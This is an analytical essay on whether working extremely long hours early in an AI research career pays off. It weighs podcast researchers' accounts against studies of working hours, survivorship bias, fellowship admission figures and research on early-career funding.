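# Advice to work extremely hard early in an AI research career

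## What the podcast guests said about working hard

People who want to do AI research sometimes hear that they should work far more than a normal week in their first years because the extra work brings outsized progress and job offers. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers who rose quickly, have talked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about their own effort, and their careers seem to support this advice. Critics object that such stories come only from people who succeeded, and that long hours burn people out. People in AI safety also disagree about how hard anyone should work when the stakes are high and time may be short.

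A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The term also refers to the community of people who do this work.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, studied computer science but is an interviewer rather than a researcher. His interviews often run past two hours, and the guests in the podcast's list of a hundred episodes from March 2023 to October 2026 include heads of AI companies, historians, economists and biologists. Most of the podcast's material on working hard comes from one March 2024 episode, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Patel talked for more than three hours with Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken, who worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of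 what goes on inside a model. They spent about half an hour on the two men's careers. Patel introduced both as good friends, and he wasn't there to challenge their answers.

### Douglas's route into Google

Douglas studied robotics as an undergraduate. He hoped to do graduate research in robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, but the programmes he wanted rejected him. He worked at the consultancy McKinsey. He wrote in the first line of his cover letter that he wanted to learn what people do at work so he could understand how to automate it.

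Douglas told Patel that he did his own research after work, from 10pm to 2am "basically every night", and spent at least six to eight hours on research and coding each weekend day. That adds up to 40 to 44 hours a week on top of his job, or 32 to 36 if the weekend figure already includes the Saturday and Sunday nights. If his McKinsey job took only 40 hours a week, he was working 72 to 84 hours in total. He was speaking from memory, and "basically" leaves room for some nights off. He also did not say how many months he kept this up, which matters to anyone thinking of copying him.

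Douglas said he spent much of that time reading papers obsessively each night, across language, vision and robotics, until he began to see the same patterns in different subfields. (He reads much less widely now that he has a research job.) Then he changed direction after reading an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems grow more capable mainly by getting larger. He decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle several kinds of data, and he got a grant of free computing time on Google's AI chips to try it.

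Douglas posted questions online about how to do this properly. James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, noticed them. Bradbury had thought he knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions, but he didn't know Douglas. He also looked at the robotics projects on Douglas's blog, and then got in touch.

As Douglas later understood it, Google hired him as an experiment. Bradbury wanted to pair someone who had a lot of enthusiasm and agency with some of the best engineers he knew. The podcast guests use "agency" to mean acting without waiting for permission and removing obstacles oneself. For the first two or three months, Bradbury, Reiner Pope, Anselm Levskaya and others taught Douglas how the design of computing systems and the design of algorithms constrain each other. Douglas thought few people were comfortable with both. Patel suggested that this kind of arrangement might work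 better than hiring someone straight from graduate school, since the newcomer learns every layer at once and has no single method to defend.

This complicates the advice to work long hours. Working nights and weekends plausibly gave Bradbury something to notice, but the quick rise inside Google followed months of close teaching by experts, which most people who work until 2am do not get. One case cannot show how much of the rise was due to the hours and how much to the teaching.

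Bricken was a graduate student admitted to work on machine learning for protein design. In his first year he cancelled a laboratory rotation to write a paper in computational neuroscience, without an adviser. Later work brought him into contact with Tristan Hume of Anthropic, where he became Hume's resident and then a permanent employee. When asked why he had contributed so much so soon, Bricken first credited luck, then the team he joined, which had five people and many untested ideas and needed someone to carry them out quickly and carefully. He gave no timetable for his work, and said that he works "quite a lot" only when Patel pressed him on why others had not done the same. He moved on to his agency in the same sentence.

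### Description and advice

Much of this is description rather than advice. Douglas told Patel how he had spent his evenings, but he did not tell listeners to do the same. He credited his success at Google to both agency and work, but then talked almost entirely about agency. He thought thousands of engineers at Google, probably tens of thousands, were about as good as he was at a well-defined task, and that many might be better. His advantage, he thought, was in picking very important problems that nobody had solved, often because one team was waiting on another. He would then take on the whole problem himself and keep arguing for it, with increasing urgency, until someone dealt with it. He traced part of this habit to McKinsey, where he had seen how often things fail to happen because nobody cares enough to take responsibility.

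He also told Patel that "caring an unbelievable amount" was among the most important things. Someone who cares that much checks every detail and fixes parts of the system that are somebody else's job. He brought up a story about the basketball player LeBron James, who expected everyone in the NBA to be incredibly good and found that players relaxed once they were financially secure. Douglas thought the story did not quite fit AI research, where in his experience most people care deeply. If most colleagues already care, a newcomer has less to gain from caring than a player in the basketball story.

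The plainest call to work hard in the conversation came from the host, Patel. Douglas had mentioned going into the office over the Christmas break and finding Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most celebrated engineers, programming side by side. He had also worked on some projects with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Patel said that people at large companies have competed hard through school and college to get there, and then take it easy just when they should put "the pedal to the metal". They could be going in at weekends to program with Brin, he said. His advice is for people a large company has already hired, so it does not bear directly on how an outsider gets in. The benefit in the example is time with senior people in a nearly empty building, which would shrink if everyone followed the advice.

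Instead of agreeing, Douglas replied that many of his colleagues choose to put a good life with their families first, and that they do wonderful work in the hours they work. They may not work the hours start-ups are famous for, but they know Google's systems so thoroughly that they get a lot done in each hour. He was grateful to them for maintaining things the world depends on, with little thanks and less publicity than AI research gets. He considered himself lucky to be at a stage of life where he could "work every hour of the week" without giving up as much. His story is the one that best supports long hours, yet he treated them as a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others, and he did not call his colleagues' choice a mistake.

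Bricken made the remark closest to the long-hours advice a minute later, after Patel described how he invites well-known guests. For nearly all of them, Patel spends a week preparing sample questions to send with the invitation. He would have guessed a one in ten chance of success, but every guest he approached this way had accepted. Bricken replied that a friend had once told him it is amazing how quickly a person can become world-class at something, because most people are not trying that hard. They put in perhaps 20 actual hours, so anyone who will "go ham" (go all out) can get very far, fairly fast.

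Bricken was passing on an unnamed friend's opinion about becoming good at "something", with no mention of AI research. If the competition really does 20 hours of concentrated work a week, 40 such hours would double that, and a person could "go ham" within an ordinary working week. The remark is compatible with an 80-hour week but does not require one. Bricken also gave no support for the guess about how little other people work, and it fits poorly with Douglas's view that most AI researchers care deeply.

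Douglas supported the remark with his experience as a foil fencer. He had ranked about 42nd in the world at best, and in one Olympic cycle he was next in line for a place if a qualified team was disqualified. He had learned from fencing what very hard work could do. Fencing has a long record of rewarding practice and a ranking that shows who is ahead. Research has no equally clear record or ranking, so his experience may explain his confidence better than it explains how laboratories choose people.

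Nobody in the conversation named a number of hours to aim for.

### The advice to students in 2025

A year later, the emphasis had changed. In March 2025, Patel took listeners' questions with Bricken and Douglas, who had by then joined Anthropic, in *AMA*, an "ask me anything" episode. One listener asked what a 17-year-old starting college should study, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) might arrive.

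Douglas expected each person's leverage to grow by a large factor every year. Software engineers were already telling him that they worked twice as fast as the year before, or five times as fast in an unfamiliar programming language, and he thought they would later manage teams of AI systems. He expected deep technical knowledge to still matter in four years, because somebody has to direct those teams. He also advised getting close to the frontier of a field, where the problems are remarkably obvious. Bricken recommended learning fundamentals with AI tools from the start, and distrusted any subject built on memorising facts. Patel was sceptical of career advice in general and told people to try things.

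Working time came up once, in another part of the episode. Patel asked whether the prospect of AGI had changed how his guests lived. Bricken said he had stopped paying into his pension, while Douglas said it had not really changed his life: "I just, like, work all the time." When Patel asked whether he would be doing that anyway, Douglas thought he would probably be working very intensely at whatever he had picked. His account suggests that he works long hours because of his temperament, which a listener cannot adopt on advice, rather than because of short timelines (estimates that AI will soon match the best human researchers).

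Patel himself praised effort more openly. His favourite lesson from Robert Caro's biographies of Lyndon Johnson was what Johnson told the students he coached in debate, "If you do everything, you'll win." Patel described three levels of effort: a reasonable amount that gets most of the result, doing the whole thing, and going further, to the point where it is an unreasonable use of time. Johnson would try that last level too. Douglas and Patel had quoted the same line to each other in 2024. The line is about thoroughness, and it implies long hours only if there is a lot to do.

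Patel returned to the subject in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, when he asked the two researchers what a student or someone early in a career should plan for. No one mentioned working hours in that part of the conversation. Douglas asked listeners to imagine having ten engineers, or a whole company, working for them and to consider which problems they would tackle. He told them to gain technical depth in biology, computer science or physics. Patel objected that this was a lot to learn, and Douglas replied that everyone now has a perfect tutor. Bricken urged people to let go of old ways of working and to "just be lazier", by which he meant handing tedious tasks to an AI agent. He warned that working out which tasks to hand over takes careful thought at first. He also told newcomers from other fields that they didn't need anyone's permission to start.

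Douglas and Bricken did not take back anything they had said in 2024. Patel had asked them then how they themselves had got ahead, whereas in 2025 he asked what a student should do. Still, when invited twice to advise beginners directly, they recommended things other than hard work, which counts against a strong reading of the 2024 episode. They did so even though Bricken ended the May conversation by saying that interpretability needed more people and that he did not think there was much time.

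### Other guests

Few other guests have made a comparable claim. In March 2023 Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, why he had made several breakthroughs when most scientists make none. Sutskever found the question hard. "I try really hard, I give it everything I've got," he said, and he thought that was the whole explanation. It is even less detailed than Douglas's, and it doesn't explain why equally determined researchers have made no breakthroughs. Later in the interview, while leading up to a question about life after AGI, Patel guessed that Sutskever was working 80-hour weeks. Sutskever answered the question without confirming or correcting the number.

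Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Patel a partly opposing view in June 2024. He said that peak productivity matters more than average productivity for the way he works. His work flows for a couple of months at a time, and at other times he turns ideas over in the background. He made an exception for jobs such as chief executive, which need steady output. Patel objected that graduating top of his class at Columbia University must have taken consistency. Aschenbrenner replied that he had enjoyed the courses, and admitted that he was not very good at "eating glass", or grinding through unpleasant work. His account suggests that a heavy schedule every week could be the wrong target for people who work this way.

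Aschenbrenner had also worked long hours himself, putting in 70-hour weeks for almost a year on a team of four at the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The foundation collapsed abruptly in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. The work was philanthropy rather than AI research, and Aschenbrenner did not blame the hours when he told Patel that the experience had taught him about judging the character of the people one works for.

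Only four people on the podcast support the long-hours advice. Douglas does so by example, Bricken through a friend's remark, and Sutskever in a couple of sentences, while Patel pushes the idea hardest. When Patel published the May 2025 episode, he promised a third version for the following year, but the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode list through October 2026 doesn't include one. None of the published chapter headings for its interviews from late August through October 2026 are about careers, though guests may mention effort under other headings.

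## How extra hours could speed research and lead to a job

Douglas and Bricken said much more about how hard they had worked than about how the work led to results or a job. Extra hours could help a newcomer learn faster, make more attempts, finish something an employer notices, or spend more time around senior people. These routes can fail for different reasons, and not all of them require working long weeks.

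### Learning that compounds

In his talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) recalled discovering, after three or four years at Bell Labs, that his colleague John Tukey was slightly younger than he was but knew far more. He asked their boss, Hendrik Bode, how that was possible. Bode told him he would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for that many years. Hamming concluded that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest. He said that if two people have about the same ability, the one who works 10% more will "more than twice outproduce" the other.

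A simple model is enough to check this. Let K be a researcher's productivity as a multiple of where it started, g the yearly growth rate of someone who works normal hours, h the hours worked relative to normal, and t the number of years. If learning compounds with time spent, then

K = exp(g·h·t).

With 7% growth for 40 years, a person on normal hours ends up about 16 times as productive as at the start, and a person who works 10% more (h = 1.1) ends up about 22 times as productive, a ratio of 1.32. The ratio of their total output over the whole career, including the extra hours, is 1.34, well short of double.

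For a tenth more work to double a person's productivity, productivity must grow by about 17% a year. But if each tenth of normal hours doubles productivity, a normal schedule doubles it ten times, so even an ordinary colleague would finish about 1,000 times as productive as at the start. In a later written version of the talk, Hamming put the interest rate at "well over 6%" and said that one extra hour a day would much more than double a lifetime's output. With an eight-hour day, doubling it would take a rate of about 14%. His numbers are better read as emphasis, although a third more output for a tenth more work would still be well worth the effort.

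The best argument for working long hours early is that beginners improve by more than 7% a year. Suppose a newcomer working 40 hours a week doubles in skill in the first year. By the same formula, a newcomer working 60 hours would finish the year 1.41 times as skilled as the one working 40. An experienced researcher growing at 7% would finish less than 4% more skilled by working the same extra hours. This assumes that people learn as much in the sixtieth hour of the week as in the fortieth.

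It also assumes that learning never levels off. If skill instead approaches a ceiling, following 1 − exp(−g·h·t) with g equal to 1, a person working double hours has 86% of the full skill after a year, compared with 63% for a person working normal hours. After three years the figures are 99.8% and 95%, so the lead has almost gone. The harder worker still reaches each level in half the time, which could decide who gets a job if places are few or if the hiring bar (the minimum output or skill an organisation requires of a new hire) is rising.

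Ethan Perez, who supervises AI safety research at Anthropic, has told new collaborators that he thinks most people can become good, or better than good, at empirical alignment research in roughly 6 to 18 months. This research uses experiments to work out how to get AI systems to behave as intended. He attributes most of the required skills to deliberate practice rather than talent, and says that about six months in, he was still bad at turning ideas into working code quickly. Perez doesn't say how many hours a week his range assumes, but if it assumes 40 and progress depends only on total hours, a 60-hour week would shorten it to between 4 and 12 months. He believes hard work helps a lot, but he counts productive hours, mostly those spent coding and running experiments, and he finds it is often easier to make hours more productive than to add more.

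People who worked hard disagree about which activities teach the most. Douglas gave much of the credit to the nights he spent reading papers across several fields, while Perez ranks most reading well below running one's own experiments.

Some of Hamming's friends at Bell Labs worked as hard as he did, or harder, and accomplished less. He compared a researcher without a goal to a drunken sailor, whose steps go in random directions and partly cancel out. After n steps the sailor is typically only about √n steps from the start, while someone walking in a straight line has covered n. By that comparison, doubling the hours without a sense of direction gets a person about 1.4 times as far. For some years Hamming kept Friday afternoons free to think about where computing was heading. He reckoned this at 10% of his time, about the same as the extra effort that was supposed to double a person's output.

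### More attempts

Long hours could also help someone who learns nothing from them, simply by producing more work for other people to come across. If each public piece of work has an independent chance p of catching the attention of somebody who hires, the chance that at least one of n pieces does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, four pieces give a 19% chance, eight give 34% and sixteen give 56%. Each additional piece adds less than the one before, but the chance keeps rising.

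Douglas had something like this in mind when he talked about "shots on goal". In *How LLMs actually think*, Bricken had just told Patel that he met Tristan Hume of Anthropic by chance, when he joined a small group chatting at a conference and mentioned what he was working on. He thought he would probably have applied to Anthropic anyway, but at least a year later. Douglas replied that going to conferences at all makes that kind of luck more likely, and that his own independent projects had been a way to "manufacture luck". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this increasing one's "luck surface area". Bricken's meeting with Hume took a conference trip and a conversation, which is much less work than a year of late nights.

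Under this formula, producing more work doesn't help if quality falls in proportion. Someone who rushes to produce eight pieces instead of four, and so halves each one's chance to 2.5%, has an overall chance of 18%, slightly lower than before. Four pieces with a 10% chance each do about as well as eight with 5%. The attempts also may not be independent. If all eight share the same weakness, or the same few people see them all and aren't interested, the later ones add very little.

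The case for volume is stronger within a project. Perez points out that there are usually many reasonable ideas to try and no way to tell which will work, so the fifth or the twentieth may be the first to succeed. If each idea has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 41% with five ideas and 88% with twenty. A failed experiment does little harm and the researcher often learns something from it, whereas a weak public post can exhaust a reader's patience.

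But working longer hours doesn't make an experiment run faster. Perez advises keeping experiments that are run often under about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight. The researcher reads the result in the morning, decides what to try next, writes the code and starts the next run before going home. Staying until midnight doesn't produce a second result that day unless the researcher has other experiments to run alongside the first.

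### Work that employers notice

According to Douglas, the people who hire look for agency and the ability to do something at a world-class level. One of his examples is Andy Jones, who wrote a paper that used board games to study scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI systems improve as they get larger. The work needed little computing power, showed great engineering skill and addressed the most topical problem of the time. Jones didn't come from a typical academic background, but as Douglas understood it, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to hire him almost as soon as the paper came out.

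Simon Boehm wrote a guide to making matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, run fast on a graphics chip. Douglas considers it the reference guide on the subject and would see work like that as an immediate reason to interview or hire someone.

A year later Douglas made a similar recommendation to Patel. He suggested performance engineering, which means getting a model to run as fast as the hardware allows. He thought anyone who built an extremely efficient version of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on Google's, Amazon's or Nvidia's chips would have a "pretty high likelihood" of a job offer, because labs can trust relatively few people with a model's performance from end to end. He suggested that those who prefer to write papers build on Jones's work by asking how reinforcement learning scales, and whether it teaches a model new abilities or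 only makes it better at finding answers it could already reach.

Strangers can check this sort of work. A program's speed can be timed, and Jones's experiments were cheap enough for others to repeat. Such work therefore helps a newcomer without credentials more than a clever essay would. It also favours one excellent piece over many decent ones, so it raises p rather than n in the formula above. Douglas didn't say how many hours either man had spent, and two memorable cases cannot show how often such work goes unnoticed.

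Good public work does not replace the ordinary hiring process. Bricken still had to go through all the standard interviews, he told Patel, and Douglas added that everyone does. Patel thought this was stupid when the person hiring has good taste. Bricken answered that some people seem really great but turn out to be unable to code, and that Anthropic takes references very seriously because it can learn only so much from interviews. A project may get someone an interview, but the hours spent polishing it are poorly used if they leave its author unable to program in that interview.

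### Being near senior people

Douglas said there was "surprising alpha", meaning an unexpected advantage, in being one of the people who go into the office every day, though he didn't think it ought to matter so much. At Google he became close friends with leaders this way and could argue directly to them for one plan over another, which he thought people should do sparingly. On his Christmas visits to the office, Dean and Ghemawat told him stories about crawling under floorboards to rewire data centres and saving a few bytes in a compiler's instructions. He also found that Google's experts would happily teach him everything they knew if he sat down with them.

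A newcomer gains unwritten knowledge and some trust by being in the right place at the right time. Total hours matter less here. Hamming got much the same benefit from lunch. He wasn't learning much from eating with the mathematicians at Bell Labs, so he moved to the physics table, with Shockley, Brattain and Bardeen, who would share a Nobel Prize for the transistor. Later, when fame and promotions had taken the best of the physicists away, he moved to the chemists' table.

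Hamming also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in a year than those who left them open, but later seemed to be working on slightly the wrong problems. He admitted that he could not prove which caused which. If open doors did help people choose better problems, a newcomer who works alone every night gives up some of the conversations that would show which work is worth doing. An outsider without a job has few chances for such conversations anyway, apart from conferences, shared projects and fellowships.

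### What studies of hours found

The most careful evidence on long weeks comes from British munitions factories, mostly in 1916. The economist John Pencavel reanalyzed 122 weekly records of four groups of workers, most of them women. *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a review by the scheduling-software company Soon, sets out his estimates. In weeks shorter than 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. From 49 hours upwards, 1% more hours came with only about 0.17% more output, which is hard to distinguish from zero. At that rate, going from 50 hours to 60 adds about 3% to output.

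Pencavel's curve keeps rising, ever more slowly, until about 63 hours, though people sometimes say output stops rising at 50. Output at 70 hours is close to output at 56. Few of the recorded weeks were that long, so the top of the curve is uncertain. The day of rest had a clearer effect, and going without it lowered output by about 10%. He estimates that workers produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days.

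Research is very different from munitions work, which was repetitive, physical and mostly paid by the piece. A tired munitions worker made fewer shells, but a tired researcher can make a mistake that wastes a week, so long hours could hurt research output more. They could also hurt it less, because a researcher can switch from hard thinking to reading or tidying code. The munitions pattern, in which output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 and then flattened, may therefore not hold for research in either range.

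Phone work is a little closer to an office job. In a study of 332 agents at a Dutch call centre by Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann, which Soon also reviews, agents handled about 0.9% more calls on days when they worked 1% longer, with no threshold. However, they averaged under five hours a day, and the longest recorded week was 43 hours, so the study can't help someone choose between 50 and 80 hours a week.

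Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Research Activities on Biomedical Students' Mental Health*, surveyed 1,079 biomedical students in China, asking how many hours a day they spent on research and whether they had published a paper as first or joint first author. Of those who reported no daily research hours, 13% had published one. The share was 38% at five hours a day, stayed about the same up to eight, and reached 49% at fourteen or more. The share whose papers had a combined impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) above 3 kept rising with hours, from 10% at five to 27% at ten and 32% at fourteen or more.

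This result is the most favourable to long hours, but it is also one of the easiest to misread. The survey questioned each student once and compared their current hours with the papers they had written over previous years. Students further into their degrees have had more time to publish, and they may also work longer days. Ambitious students might also work longer and publish more without the extra hours causing the extra papers.

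How established academics divide their week seems to matter as well as how long they work. *The national survey of academic researchers* covered 4,388 professors in the United States, who expected to work about 50 hours a week on average. Their output per year and their output per hour of research had a correlation of 0.69, but it would have been 1 if they had all spent the same amount of time on research. Part of the gap arises because the calculation divides past publications by the hours professors expected to work in future. Much of the rest reflects teaching, administration and other duties. A newcomer without those duties could work an ordinary 40-hour week and still spend more hours on research than many professors.

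Estimates for whole countries are even weaker evidence. *Does too much work hamper innovation?* (2014) compared working time with innovative output per person across OECD members and Russia, and put the best working day at about 6.6 hours. Rich countries tend to have both shorter hours and more patents, so this comparison cannot show how long an individual should work.

Claims of working 80 hours a week are also doubtful. Fortune's *How many hours should you be working* (2011) describes an analysis by the sociologist John Robinson, who compared people's estimates with their time diaries. Those who claimed 70, 80 or more hours a week had logged fewer than 60 on average. Someone who works 80 hours because another person claims to may therefore be working a third more than that person. Managers are not much better at judging hours. Times Higher Education reports a study of more than 100 employees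 at a strategy consultancy, co-written by Erin Reid, in which some people worked 80-hour weeks while others cut theirs to 50 or 60 without their bosses noticing.

None of these studies followed AI researchers. Together they make it likely that the returns to extra hours start to fall at some point beyond a normal full-time week, but they can't show where that point is for a 23-year-old running experiments on language models.

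### When AI agents write the code

Much of the older advice assumes that researchers write the code themselves. When Perez listed what makes a strong collaborator, in the GPT-4 era, he gave 45% of the weight to implementing ideas quickly and 20% to choosing a project's direction. Once agents write most of the code, a newcomer who spends every night getting faster at coding is practising work that agents can easily do.

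An hour of human work could still become more valuable. Imagine a researcher who spends 30 hours of a 50-hour week on code and 20 on choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If agents cut the 30 hours to 5 hours of supervision, the same work takes 25 hours, so each hour produces twice as much. But choosing and interpreting now take 80% of the time instead of 40%, which leaves much less routine work to fill a long evening. If the researcher can only exercise good judgement for several hours a day, the useful week gets shorter, even though the greater value of each hour seems like a reason to work more. Computing power and the time experiments take to run may limit the research before hours or judgement do.

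Douglas's remarks to Patel in 2025 fit the idea that judgement becomes the scarce part, at least for a time. He cited Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had described himself as surrounded by a hundred thousand general intelligences and still somewhat useful because he directs them. Douglas expected many people to be in that position for a fair while, though not for ever. He said AI had improved fastest at programming because tests show whether a program works, while no such test exists for the quality of an essay. Choosing a research problem seems more like writing an essay in this respect. Even so, Douglas expected AI to do Nobel-worthy science before it wrote a prize-winning novel, because more of the steps in science can be verified.

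Agents also make it harder for each project to get noticed. A newcomer can use them to publish eight projects in the time that four used to take, but so can everyone else, and the people who hire have no more time to read than before. If twice as much work competes for the same attention, each project's chance of being noticed falls by about half, so eight projects at 2.5% each do no better than four did at 5%. A fast program or a tidy paper is also weaker evidence of its author's ability when an agent could have written most of it, so references and interviews that candidates must do without help probably matter more.

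## What the stories of successful researchers leave out

Working longer could help a newcomer learn faster or get noticed, but the careers of Douglas and Bricken can't show that long hours got them their jobs. One problem is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from people who succeeded. Others may have done the same things and failed, but they are unlikely to be interviewed on podcasts. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 newcomers work long hours, and that hours make no difference to who gets a job. About nine in ten of the successful ones will still have worked long hours, and an interviewer who meets only them will keep hearing that they did.

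Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor causes both of the things that seem linked. Very able or determined people may be more likely both to work long hours and to get a job, and they might have got the job working normal hours. Tracing the people who failed removes survivorship bias but not confounding.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, 1,000 people try to enter AI research, and 100 of them are unusually strong candidates. Of those 100, 80 work long hours, compared with 100 of the other 900. Labs hire 20% of the strong candidates and 1% of the rest, regardless of how many hours they work.

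| Group | Entrants | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, long hours | 80 | 16 |
| Strong, normal hours | 20 | 4 |
| Others, long hours | 100 | 1 |
| Others, normal hours | 800 | 8 |

An interviewer who talks to the 29 people with jobs finds that 17 of them, or 59%, worked long hours, compared with 18% of all entrants, so long hours appear to explain their success. A more careful investigator who traces all 1,000 entrants finds that labs hired 9.4% of those who worked long hours (17 of 180) and 1.5% of those who didn't (12 of 820). Long hours now seem to multiply a person's chances by more than six, although they had no effect. The gap appears because 80 of the 180 people who worked long hours were strong candidates, compared with 20 of the other 820. Someone who heard only from the 17 who were hired would also never learn that the other 163 who worked long hours got no job.

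Suppose instead that long hours double everyone's chance of a job. Labs then hire 46 people, of whom 34, or 74%, worked long hours. Someone who has heard four or five successful researchers describe their careers can't tell 74% from 59%. The podcast interviews fit both versions, so they are weak evidence for or against long hours.

Knowing about the bias may not protect people much from it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, a large randomised experiment, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. The participants then bet on a new company, with a reward for betting well. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still swayed their bets. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Do success stories cause false beliefs about success?*, the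 researchers explain that nearly any trait can look linked to success if a few successful companies happen to share it.

### Luck, money and mentors

The podcast guests named several causes of their success besides work. Bricken told Patel that he had been lucky with the timing of each career step, and that he was "very privileged to have a really nice safety net", which let him take lots of risks. A safety net could easily confound the link between hard work and success. Someone with savings or a family that would help can afford months of unpaid research and a trip to a conference, and can also wait longer for the right job.

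Without the chance meeting with Hume, Bricken would probably have reached Anthropic later, if at all. The interpretability team grew considerably after he joined, so by then there might have been less for a newcomer to take on.

Bradbury, Pope and Levskaya taught Douglas closely, and he had nearly reached the Olympics in fencing before he worked in AI. The same drive, talent or support that made him one of the world's best fencers could explain both his late nights and his rise at Google. Patel responded to the fencing story with a joke that is also a confounding explanation: "Mutational load is a thing, man." He apparently meant that people with few harmful genetic mutations tend to do well at everything.

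Patel noticed that people attribute much of their own careers to chance, but when they hear someone else's story, they assume that if one thing hadn't worked out, another would have. He wasn't sure which view was right. People may be modest about themselves, but they also know how close they came to missing an opportunity, which a listener doesn't. That is a reason to take what Bricken said about luck fairly seriously.

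### The hiring experiment, repeated

Google had hired Douglas as an experiment, and Patel asked whether it had repeated the experiment. Douglas named Enrique, his closest collaborator, who had moved from Google's search division. Enrique hadn't gone to university, and Douglas considered him the stronger engineer of the two. Jeff Dean had also told Douglas that one of Dean's most important hires came from a cold email. The sender was Chris Olah, who had no formal background in machine learning.

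Douglas and Enrique may not have been the only two people in the experiment, as Patel didn't ask about failures and Douglas didn't mention any. Even if they were, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, since at that rate both would succeed about one time in twenty. Enrique already worked at Google, so his move shows little about how outsiders get in. The method also needs somebody like Bradbury, whose time Patel valued at hundreds of millions of dollars, to find people and train them, which limits the number of places however hard applicants work. Nobody compared people who had worked long hours with people who hadn't.

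These stories still have some value. A single case refutes the belief that labs never hire researchers without a graduate degree, and Douglas offered three. A detailed story also shows how someone got hired, which hiring statistics would not. A newcomer can learn from Douglas how questions posted online led to a job, and try something similar. But nobody knows how many people posted equally good questions and heard nothing, or wore themselves out and left.

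### How many people get in

Figures from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, give some idea of the odds. In summer 2026, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Almost everyone passed the first screen. Application scoring then cut the field to 804, and mentors ranked only 189 of those as people they might take. Offers went to 6.4% of applicants for empirical research and 3.8% of applicants for policy and strategy, though people could apply for both.

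MATS's *Autumn 2026* sets the commitment at 40 hours a week, though fellows may choose to work more. The programme can cut the commitment to 20 hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities.

Chance probably plays a large part near the cut-off. A review of several years of selection by MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in, but not who did well afterwards. However, mentors rated only the people who got in. Those admitted with weak test scores had probably impressed in another way, so the test could still help predict performance across all applicants.

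MATS routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. If each application had an independent 5.7% chance of success, five would give a 25% chance of at least one offer, but repeated applications, like repeated projects, are unlikely to be independent. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, but the review could not tell whether they had improved or had kept trying because they were stronger to begin with. This confounding makes the benefit of persistence hard to measure, as it does for long hours.

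MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In May 2026 it put the figure at 80% for alumni who had finished before 2025. Both figures cover only people who got in, and 2,077 applicants got no offer in the summer of 2026 alone. The figures also don't measure how much the fellowship helped, since mentors chose people they already expected to do well.

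Some alumni are missing from the data too. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, received replies from 72 alumni, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni doing such work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were.

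MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and asked how the fellowship had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A person working alone at night can build the skills, but connections and a mentor's reference are much harder to get that way.

### How early luck grows

Sociologists call the tendency of early success to bring more success the "Matthew effect", after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) looked for it among recent PhDs who had applied for early-career grants in the Netherlands. They compared those who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed, since tiny differences in score near the cut-off are close to random.

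Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. Ten to sixteen years after the first competition, 28% of the winners and 19% of the near misses were full professors. The first grant did not lead the winners to publish more papers or better-cited ones. Part of the gap came from near misses giving up, as only 40% applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. But among those who applied, 44% of winners and 25% of near misses succeeded.

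In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) found a similar pattern among 814 British applicants. Winners later raised more money, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. Women who won were, however, cited more than women who didn't.

The effect may be smaller than the Dutch figures suggest. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) analysed 109,624 applications to six funders for *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners later got funding, compared with 15% of early losers. Near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. They attributed only about 3 points of the overall 11-point gap to the early grant itself and the rest, as in the invented example, to other differences between winners and losers.

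*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists who had applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses who had looked the same beforehand on all 11 characteristics checked. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, 16.1% of the near misses' papers over the next five years were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. This seems to show that failure helps, but it excludes the scientists who left, and a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good.

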